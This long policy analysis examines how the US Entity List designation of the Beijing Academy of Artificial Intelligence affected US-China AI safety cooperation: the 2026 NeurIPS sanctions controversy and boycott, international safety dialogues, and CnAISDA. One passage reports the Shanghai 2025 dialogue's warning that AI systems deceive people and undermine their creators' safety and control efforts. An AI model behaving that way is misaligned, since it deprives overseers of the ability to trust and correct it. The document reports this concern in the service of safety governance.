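The rule could also have worried professors who worked part-time at BAAI. NeurIPS requires everyone who submits or reviews papers to list all their affiliations, including consulting work that takes up a fifth of their time. A Tsinghua professor who was also a BAAI scholar would have had to declare both, and the organisers would have had to decide whether that person "represented" BAAI.

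### The boycott and the apology

Within days, the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, said it would no longer fund attendance at NeurIPS or recognise papers accepted there in 2026. It accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange".

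Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to referee papers for the conference and called the policy absurd. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

NeurIPS reversed the policy later that Friday. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The restriction would again apply only to organisations on the SDN list, which doesn't include BAAI.

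The boycott probably made the organisers act faster, since they apologised only hours after CAST's announcement. Their explanation could still be true, because a rule this broad would have excluded some regular contributors without any legal need, and the organisers had no obvious reason to want that.

### What the organisers got wrong in law

The organisers treated every name in a government database as if Americans could not provide it with services. That is roughly true of names on the SDN list but not of those on the other lists. Megvii and CloudWalk, for example, are on a Treasury list that bars Americans from trading in certain companies' shares, but not from reviewing their papers.

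The Entity List would not have justified a ban either. When BAAI submits a paper to NeurIPS, the information mostly goes to the United States, and the exclusion for material meant for publication should cover the reviewers' comments sent back. The exclusion also covers manuscripts sent to foreign reviewers, so BAAI researchers can generally review American papers too.

Confidential computer code might be an exception. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code with their papers and tells referees to keep it secret. If an American author never meant to release the code, giving it to a referee from BAAI might require a licence. The organisers could easily assign a different referee in such a case, without excluding any institution.

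Even the narrower rule may go further than the law requires. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals get government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned whole countries, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for an organisation on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, suggested NeurIPS should at least tell people whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

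The NeurIPS handbook did not become much clearer after the reversal. At first it linked to an OFAC page about sanctioned people and companies. By early April NeurIPS had replaced the explanation with a single line, "See the U.S. State Department Guidelines", which remained in the later version. The State Department manages neither the SDN list nor the Entity List. A BAAI researcher would have to read the apology on the conference's website to be confident of being welcome.

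### The IEEE precedent

Seven years earlier, the IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many computing journals, had made a similar mistake about the Entity List itself. After BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from refereeing papers because referees see unpublished research. The Star reports that the IEEE backed down after strong opposition from Chinese academics. By then the US Commerce Department had also clarified how the export rules applied to peer review, which allowed the IEEE to let Huawei's staff return as referees and editors.

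This precedent is more directly relevant to BAAI than the NeurIPS dispute because Huawei was on the same list. It suggests that BAAI's staff may referee for American journals as well as publish in them. The academy reported in June 2026 that *Nature*, a British journal, had published its research on the AI model Emu3 that January. It also reported that *Science*, published by an American society, had published its work with Tsinghua on a brain-data model. Neither journal seems to have treated the listing as a reason to reject the research.

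In both disputes, American organisations imposed more restrictions than the law required, then quickly corrected themselves after a public outcry. Smaller conferences and workshops might make the same mistake without anyone noticing, because a single BAAI researcher who was not invited probably could not attract international attention the way Huawei's researchers or the thousands of Chinese authors at NeurIPS could.

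### A boycott that outlasted the rule

After the apology, CAST still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists, The Wire China reported in April. Chinese researchers' careers depend heavily on publishing in venues that assessors recognise.

A researcher at a Chinese university told the magazine he was still unsure whether to submit a paper before the May deadline, partly because his collaborators worked for different institutions and had different priorities. Another scientist, who had previously helped manage reviewing at NeurIPS, said many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" in China and harm their careers. These two anonymous accounts describe how the pressure worked, but they can't be used to estimate how many people gave in to it.

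The remaining obstacle to BAAI researchers taking part in NeurIPS comes more from China than from the United States. American law lets them submit papers, and NeurIPS accepts their submissions, but a Chinese scientific body has reduced the reward for submitting. Researchers at Chinese institutes that BIS never listed have the same reason to hesitate.

CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on social media, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." The BAAI Conference could benefit if more Chinese researchers present their best work in China. It would then be more useful for foreign researchers to attend, though Chinese safety researchers might meet fewer foreign colleagues elsewhere.

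China has enough researchers to make this a realistic option. Authors based in China led 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York publisher, issued in 2025. That was double the 2020 level, its director of publications told The Wire China.

### The December 2026 conference

There are no attendance figures yet for NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Demand appears strong, since the organisers ran waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta before reopening registration for the remaining places. Not all Chinese researchers withdrew from organising the conference. The committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University, who helps run the tutorials, and a track chair from the Chinese company Ant Group.

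Holding meetings in Sydney and Paris helps Chinese researchers who can't get American visas. Roudi and Zador favoured holding more conferences outside the United States, and some critics of the March rule wanted the NeurIPS Foundation to leave the country too. For BAAI, where the meeting is held matters more than where the foundation is based, because an American foundation is already allowed to publish its papers.

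The total number of submissions will be a poor measure of the boycott's effect, because submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025 and could rise again even if many Chinese researchers stayed away. The share of accepted papers with authors in China would be a better measure. Comparing universities with companies would be better still, because CAST's assessments probably matter less to an engineer at Alibaba than to a young professor.

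NeurIPS could also help to identify BAAI researchers who use a university's name on their papers, because it publishes authors' declared affiliations, including part-time ones. A fall in their number between 2025 and 2026 would not by itself show that the listing had discouraged them, because the boycott began in the same year.

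## What happened to the safety dialogues in which the academy took part?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have continued since the listing, but BAAI has had a smaller part in them. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting in March 2024, and people from BAAI signed all three statements issued before the listing. BAAI did not host the next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, and nobody from BAAI signed its statement. No organiser appears to have publicly explained this change or mentioned the Entity List.

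Listed organisations have still taken part in other meetings on AI safety. A BAAI researcher contributed to a meeting in Singapore a month after the academy was listed. Someone from Huawei, which BIS listed in 2019, contributed to the follow-up in 2026.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum held it with two local partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman among the signatories. People from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and from the Chinese model developer StepFun also signed.

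The subject was AI systems that deceive people. The signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They wanted developers to be required to test advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They also called for red lines that countries could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design.

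Afterwards the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as they had in Beijing. The Shanghai hosts evidently had good government connections of their own.

| Meeting | Hosts or conveners | Signatories | Of whom from BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin | 19 | 1 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum and BAAI | 24 | 3 |
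| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and Berggruen Institute | 31 | 2 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 0 |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why BAAI's names disappeared

The fall from two BAAI signatories in Venice to none in Shanghai may not be an effect of the listing, because many people sign one of these statements and not the next. Of the 31 people who signed in Venice, 13 did not sign in Shanghai. If those 13 were a random selection, there would be about a one in six chance that both BAAI signatories were among them.

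Zhipu AI's absence makes the listing a somewhat better explanation. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025. Its chief executive had signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice, but nobody from the company signed in Shanghai. If signatories had dropped out by chance, all three Venice signatories from BAAI and Zhipu would have been missing only about one time in sixteen. But three more Chinese signatories also dropped out, from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory was co-hosting the meeting, so its researcher was clearly not absent because the employer was unwelcome.

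Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan had all signed in Beijing, but none of them signed in Shanghai under any affiliation. The change therefore cannot be due to BAAI's leaders listing other affiliations, as they sometimes do on papers. The three could still have attended without signing.

There is also some evidence against a deliberate break. Two people from the Safe AI Forum contributed to *AI Deception*, the November 2025 survey that BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, advised on, so they still had at least a loose connection to him.

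The law would have allowed the organisers to invite BAAI, but this was a small meeting on a technical subject, deception, rather than an open conference. Bowman might have needed a licence to explain an unpublished method of detecting deceptive models to someone from BAAI. Leaving BAAI out would have spared the American speakers that worry. This is a plausible reason for not inviting BAAI, but nobody has said it was the organisers' reason.

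### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's report lists Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories and doesn't mention the academy. Universities mostly report on their own staff, so someone from the academy may still have signed.

The London meeting also provides little evidence about BAAI's standing as a host, because the series has alternated between Europe and China and a Chinese institute was unlikely to host a meeting in Britain. The only evidence that BAAI lost its role as host is therefore the choice of Shanghai in 2025. Shanghai would have been a natural choice even without the listing, because Yao helped to found the series and runs one of the Shanghai hosts.

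The London statement dealt with AI-enabled attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected that within a year, attackers with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model would legally have to be tested before release. They also recommended that countries share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. They wrote that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

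Some of the advice applies directly to developers like BAAI. The signatories considered the safeguards on open-weight models especially fragile, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. They therefore asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. BAAI would be a useful participant in that discussion because it releases so many open models.

The change of subject from deception to misuse may suit Chinese officials. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is a firsthand account by four China specialists of what they saw and heard around the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, concluded that Chinese regulators would probably show little interest in proposals about losing control of AI. He thought proposals to stop people misusing it for cyber, biological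 or chemical attacks had better prospects.

Working together on cyberattacks or pathogens is politically easier, but it is legally harder for BAAI because the experts soon need to exchange details they can't safely publish, such as unpatched software flaws.

### BAAI and Huawei in Singapore

On 26 April 2025 Singapore held a meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) lists Juntao Dai of BAAI as a contributor. It also lists staff of the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean safety institutes and of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhang Hongjiang contributed too, as chairman of the company WIZ.AI and adviser to a foundation.

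Dai's presence is the clearest evidence that a BAAI researcher could take part in an international safety meeting after the listing. The organisers had probably sent their invitations before 25 March, so it doesn't show that they would have invited BAAI afterwards. But they had six weeks to reconsider before they published the academy's name beside those of American companies on 8 May.

The subject also suited a listed institute, because scientists can discuss research priorities without going into unpublished technical details. Tegmark and colleagues looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Their examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and some verification methods.

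The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists no contributors from BAAI, but it does list Xiao Yajun of Huawei, which is also on the Entity List. The other contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. The organisers therefore had no general rule against Entity List organisations, and the presence of one did not keep American companies away. The organisers might still have been warier of BAAI than of Huawei, or BAAI might have declined to take part. Only about a dozen Chinese institutions are represented among the contributors, so BAAI's absence is not remarkable.

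Chinese participation as a whole grew, even though BAAI was absent. In 2025, two of the eight scientists on the planning committee came from Chinese institutions, both from Tsinghua. In 2026, five of the 14 members of the steering committee did, from Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group also joined.

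### CnAISDA, a network with a listed member

BAAI also belongs to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The network's other members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

When Singer and colleagues examined the network in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, budget or research teams of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues think that using a network also spared the government from choosing one institution over its rivals.

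CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in talks abroad. It launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit, and Fu Ying publicly presented it as equivalent to other countries' safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. At the launch it proposed that the United Nations be the main forum for AI governance, with the national institutes leading discussion of common risks. It also called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

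BIS listed BAAI about six weeks later. Singer and colleagues warned that the listing "could erect further barriers to interaction with CnAISDA's constituent institutions". That October, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same three researchers called it a "stumbling block" that was "sure to have a chilling effect". They added that the Entity List doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but that its exact boundaries are unclear in a technical field like AI.

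Both warnings are predictions, and neither article names a cancelled meeting or a foreign institute that refused to deal with CnAISDA. "Non-commercial" is also a poor guide to what the law restricts, because the restrictions depend on what someone sends to BAAI, not on whether anyone pays.

The listing doesn't cover CnAISDA's other members, so a foreign institute could share a private test with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It would need to make sure the laboratory didn't pass the test to BAAI, but a written agreement could deal with that.

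Cautious partners might have had doubts about CnAISDA even if BIS had never listed BAAI. CCID says its work includes testing services for the military industry and helping to turn "military-civilian innovation" into products. A foreign institute that refused to deal with any network with defence links would have had to refuse CnAISDA from the start.

### Contacts with other countries' institutes

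CnAISDA has met foreign experts since the listing. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it held several well-attended panels where Chinese and foreign speakers discussed ways to verify agreements and the risks from AI agents. Its members have also met staff from national institutes without using the network's name. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were in Singapore with British, Japanese and Korean institute staff in both 2025 and 2026, and CAICT researchers were there in 2026.

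The Shanghai AI Laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's software for testing models, in evaluations it published in July 2025. The institute makes Inspect freely available, so the laboratory's use of it is evidence of shared methods more than of personal contact. No joint test or formal agreement between CnAISDA and the British or American institute appears to have been announced. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations before the listing, but neither side seems to have described how those contacts developed.

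The American institute was always the least likely partner for CnAISDA, and would probably have had little to do with it even if BAAI had not been put on the Entity List. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which listed BAAI and in June 2025 renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its founding director had resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to office. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Of the $11 million the United States had pledged to the international network of safety institutes, $3.8 million was to come through a foreign aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled.

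### What changes when the host changes

Much of the exchange in China now takes place in Shanghai or through Tsinghua. Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in 2025 and 2026, saw a growing group of safety organisations there. Writing with Graylin and colleagues, he names CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), CAICT, a standards committee and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He does not name BAAI, but he was describing a conference in Shanghai, and BAAI had held its own in Beijing a month earlier.

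According to Triolo, institutions in Shanghai build the tools for testing models, while those in Beijing work out which risks matter and how to govern them. He attributes the Beijing work to Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute, which is led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and neither organisation depends on BAAI.

Foreign scientists probably gain from the change on technical work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed plan for managing the most serious risks from advanced models, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Visitors who want to compare ways of testing for such risks have more to discuss at the Shanghai laboratory than at BAAI, whose platform mostly measured capability.

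Shanghai also offers access to more powerful people, but attending can be politically awkward. Xi Jinping gave the keynote in July 2026, and the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The day before the conference opened, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative based in the city. No major Western democracy joined. A Western official might hesitate to appear at an event so closely tied to Chinese diplomacy, even for a technical session.

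The dialogues have mainly lost participants, and agreements on safe development matter more when the companies building the models take part. Three BAAI leaders signed in Beijing, as did the head of Zhipu, which grew out of the same Beijing research community as BAAI. StepFun's co-founder signed in Shanghai, so the new hosts could reach a model developer, but no one from Zhipu or ByteDance did.

American companies may be more comfortable with the new hosts. Bowman signed the Shanghai statement while working at Anthropic, but the organisers of BAAI's 2025 and 2026 conferences named no speaker from a leading Western AI company. Bowman had also signed in Venice, however, so he may have come because of the series rather than its hosts.

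The new hosts could also be put on the Entity List. The Pentagon's research list already includes one of Tsinghua's centres, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, like BAAI, trains advanced models with government support. If BIS listed the laboratory too, organisers would have to find another host or a way to work with a listed one.

### Other unofficial meetings

Foreign groups have continued to visit Beijing. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar with Yao and other researchers. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the organization hosted a delegation at its Beijing office from a roundtable on AI and security launched by the UN's disarmament research institute. On 6 July 2026 Tsinghua's governance institute and the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance, held an event in Geneva for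 nearly 200 people from governments, companies and universities (I-AIIG, 2026).

These meetings show that channels to Chinese experts remain open, but it is unclear from them whether exchange moved away from BAAI, because Tsinghua and Concordia AI had many foreign contacts before March 2025 and would probably have held similar events anyway.

Some proposals at the 2026 World AI Conference would be easy for a listed institute to join. Speakers at one session argued that countries with different AI laws could still cooperate by agreeing on common terms for AI accidents, a standard form for reporting them and a shared set of tests. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common rules to avoid collisions. BAAI could help write public definitions and tests without anyone needing a licence, but reporting the technical details of a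 real accident to BAAI would be more difficult.

### Official talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments last held their own dialogue on AI in May 2024, ten months before the listing, so the listing didn't interrupt it. They had not resumed it by late 2025. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in autumn 2025, Xi said the countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up, according to AI Safety in China.

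The US government has also shown little interest in global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United States took part only at working level in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that a White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth.

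The two countries still meet in regional forums. On 24 July 2026 China hosted an AI forum of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), to which the United States belongs. Members issued a statement encouraging development that puts safety first and support for open-source models with strong safeguards (APEC, 2026). BAAI could easily endorse both aims.

Graylin and colleagues expected Trump and Xi to meet on 24 September 2026, and Triolo wrote that their governments would hold their first discussion of safeguards for the most advanced models that month. Both accounts predate the meeting, so they don't cover its outcome. Graylin's Chinese contacts told him that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as their main complaint, which gives Beijing a reason to raise these restrictions in talks about AI.

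Official talks would not by themselves make it easier to work with BAAI. American diplomats can already meet its scientists, and an agreement to test models together would leave the licence requirement in place unless BIS changed it. The Chinese government could more easily nominate the Shanghai AI Laboratory for joint testing, since the laboratory has more experience of safety testing and its partners would not need a BIS licence to send it ordinary test software.

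## Do the security gains justify the cost to safety cooperation?

The listing probably brings the United States a modest security gain and probably does modest harm to safety cooperation. Part of that harm brings no security benefit, because it comes from people avoiding contact that the law allows. The size of the gain depends mainly on whether BAAI does work for the Chinese armed forces, which outsiders can't check.

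The Wire China argued against the listing in April 2025, reporting that it would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. BAAI had already said that the decision "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI", according to Chen. Singer and his co-authors at Carnegie shared the worry. On the other side are BIS and analysts who want strict controls on China's whole AI industry, such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Few on either side have written about BAAI at length. FDD's May 2025 comment to BIS doesn't mention the academy, so its arguments apply to BAAI only as one Chinese developer among many.

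### What the listing keeps from BAAI

BAAI has trained large models on Nvidia chips. If it also builds models for a military customer, an American company that supplies it is helping that customer. Because other rules already covered the most advanced chips, the listing mainly keeps BAAI from benefiting from the January 2026 relaxation and from getting American commercial software and private know-how.

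BAAI's main defence is that it gives its results away. But even an institute that publishes every model it makes needs chips to make the next one, so some critics are wrong to conclude that there is little left to deny BAAI. FDD regards Chinese open models as a problem in themselves, because developers around the world can adopt them cheaply and Chinese companies benefit from the improvements. On that view, slowing BAAI down also slows the supply of free models to the Chinese military.

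China's military has plenty of other suppliers, which weakens FDD's argument. DeepSeek and Moonshot also release strong open models, so hindering BAAI hardly changes what an army laboratory can download. The listing would matter much more if BAAI did private work for the armed forces, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it does.

Hardware controls have some effect. Chinese engineers told Alvin Graylin in July 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Graylin concluded that US controls do burden Chinese developers, but that each further restriction achieves less because those developers have reorganised around the shortage.

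### Can safety work help a rival?

Some methods that make AI safer also make it more useful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. This reduces harmful answers, but it also makes the model a better product or military assistant. Guest and Williams add that research into how models work internally, which many people pursue for safety reasons, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

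Sharing testing methods can also help a rival improve its models, because evaluators look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved models' results on many tasks. An evaluator who shared a technique like that before it became public would help a rival get better results from its own models.

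Both of these examples are now public, so BAAI already has them. The danger is in methods that American companies still keep private, and sending those to BAAI generally requires a licence. But an American could share many of the same methods with the Shanghai AI Laboratory without one. If the aim were to keep useful techniques from leaking through safety research, a rule about techniques would work better than a rule about one institute. Supporters of the listing can fairly answer that BIS cited defence work as its reason instead.

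They are also right that BAAI's openness about safety doesn't disprove that charge. Huang Tiejun could sincerely fear losing control of AI even if another team at BAAI worked for the army. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), who wanted more dialogue with China, called BAAI a "quasi-government organization" in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers. They described it as one of the leading developers of advanced models, with arguably no American equivalent. They expected Chinese participants in general to have closer government ties than Americans, but didn't think this was a reason to exclude them.

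### What the United States might lose

China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania warned of a "massive loss" if researchers stopped exchanging ideas across borders. The US government may also lose insight into China's AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks for what they reveal about China's progress and weaknesses. Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus urges Washington to see research cooperation as "intelligence, not concession".

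People who distrust China can accept this argument, but information flows both ways. Guest and Williams warn that participants might accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Americans can also learn much of what they want to know from Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory, so losing BAAI removes only one source.

The value of that window is hard to estimate. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy* recommends funding FAR.AI for its part in the IDAIS meetings, but says that public arguments for such dialogues are often "extremely fuzzy" and cite trust-building without explaining how it reduces any danger.

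**The listing could weaken the Chinese researchers who worry most about extreme risks.** Guest, Aird and Heide warned in 2023 that meeting foreigners could hurt participants' careers or credibility if outsiders saw it as dealing with an adversary. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a voice in international discussions. If so, Chinese safety advocates gain influence at home partly because foreigners will work with them, and the listing has reduced that advantage for BAAI's leaders.

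The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't seem to have weakened China's safety researchers as a whole, since Paul Triolo saw a growing group of safety organisations in Shanghai. According to Graylin and colleagues, a leading safety researcher there joked that Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". BAAI's leaders may have lost standing while AI safety gained support.

Critics can also say that the United States has taught Chinese institutes that cooperation will not protect them. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, its leaders signed the red lines, and BIS listed it a year later. But if hosting a dialogue did bring protection, a military laboratory could avoid being listed by hosting one. It is harder to dismiss the milder complaint that BIS gave no public sign that it had considered how to preserve the safety work while restricting the rest. Graylin's Chinese contacts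 were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep its agreements. They had many grievances, so it is impossible to say how much BAAI's listing added to their distrust.

The best argument against the listing is that it deters lawful contact. Most open exchange remains legal, as supporters point out, but researchers often don't understand the listing that way. In 2024 George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* told staff that the US government had determined that several newly listed Chinese institutions engaged in activities contrary to national security. A professor who read no further would probably cancel a meeting with one of them, even if it was legal.

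Someone who supports the listing because it denies BAAI chips has no reason to want that meeting cancelled. But some sceptics think the talks themselves do harm. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel sets out their case in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The sceptics believe China can use talks to look responsible and put off binding rules while giving up very little. The two governments may also mean different things by words like "secure" and "controllable", which would make an agreement worth less than it seems. Kimmel accepts much of this but thinks both countries still gain from working on dangers they share. He would leave the dispute over export controls to the economic talks.

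### Do chip limits make AI less safe?

Several people in Shanghai also argued to Graylin that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories short of it cut corners on testing.

A shortage of chips could reduce safety work. Thorough safety tests use chips that a company also needs to train models and serve customers. Testers run the model many times, often on long tasks, and have to start again when the developers retrain it. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes up engineers who could be working on safety.

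But Graylin also reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with government rules, which are mainly about political content. A company that does only the required testing would probably use extra computing power for a bigger model. The people making the argument want more chips, so they have an interest in it being true.

Triolo is more optimistic about the laboratories. He says the Shanghai AI Laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem and tests models throughout their development. Such a laboratory might well use more chips for more testing. But the Shanghai laboratory built its testing programme under the same US controls as everyone else, which suggests that willingness matters more than hardware. It also has government support, so a private company under commercial pressure might behave differently.

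More chips could even reduce safety. Guest and Williams point out that helping a rival catch up may intensify the race between developers, and a closer race gives them more reason to skimp on safety. This argument is as speculative as the claim it opposes.

If a shortage of computing power were the main obstacle to testing, Chinese developers with good access to Nvidia chips should test more thoroughly than those without it. Researchers could check this by comparing developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu. Triolo reports that Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, while Zhipu trained a version of one model on Huawei hardware. Researchers could also check whether companies that gained chips after January 2026 did more testing. No one appears to have published either comparison.

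This argument is mostly about US chip policy in general, which would limit BAAI even if BIS took it off the Entity List.

### Topics that rivals can discuss at low risk

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, tried to identify which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They asked whether joint work would advance AI everywhere, help one side catch up, expose other secrets or let a partner do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

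Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate with relatively little risk on verification and shared protocols. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and mostly confirms what a country has already declared. Shared protocols include safety frameworks and standards for reporting accidents, and mostly record what both sides already know. Cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations looked harder, but they don't think rivals should avoid it altogether, since a test for biased answers, for example, reveals little.

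They draw a parallel with the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. It may sometimes be harder to verify AI without revealing secrets, because an inspector in a data centre could also learn about its chips and security.

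Guest and Williams drew up a similar list of safer topics. It includes red lines, lessons from regulation, and some technical subjects, such as how to detect abnormal behaviour in a model or stop it from seeking power. Both lists rest on expert judgement rather than on measurements of what leaked in past dialogues.

A topic also has to be politically possible. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents. Kimmel drew on that paper for a poll in which he asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for official talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety.

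The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress only on nuclear risk and on using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance across the whole group, the leading topics also included chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and risks from terrorists and other non-state actors. He found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much.

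The two bodies of work support different conclusions, since official talks look most promising on misuse, which is also the area where technical details are most dangerous to share.

### Two cases: naming accidents and testing for misuse

| | Agreeing on terms for AI incidents | Jointly testing models for biological or cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What partners exchange | Definitions, levels of severity, a reporting form | Test tasks, prompting methods, results, perhaps access to test systems |
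| What BAAI could learn that it shouldn't | Details of secret American accidents, if someone uses them as examples | Which steps towards a weapon American experts think are hardest; private ways to get more out of a model; unpatched software flaws |
| What Americans could learn that China would want to protect | Details of secret Chinese accidents | The abilities of unreleased Chinese models; weaknesses in Chinese networks |
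| A safer way to do it | Use public or invented examples | Each side tests separately and reports only whether a model crossed an agreed threshold |

Agreeing on terms is easier, and there is a precedent in the glossary by Brookings and Tsinghua, which gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. Neither country had to change its policies to produce it.

The two governments now have a practical use for such work. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security. Officials will need to agree on which incidents those are. But shared terms won't guarantee that anyone responds. Kimmel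 recalls that during the Chinese balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect the US defence secretary's call on a line the two countries had set up for emergencies.

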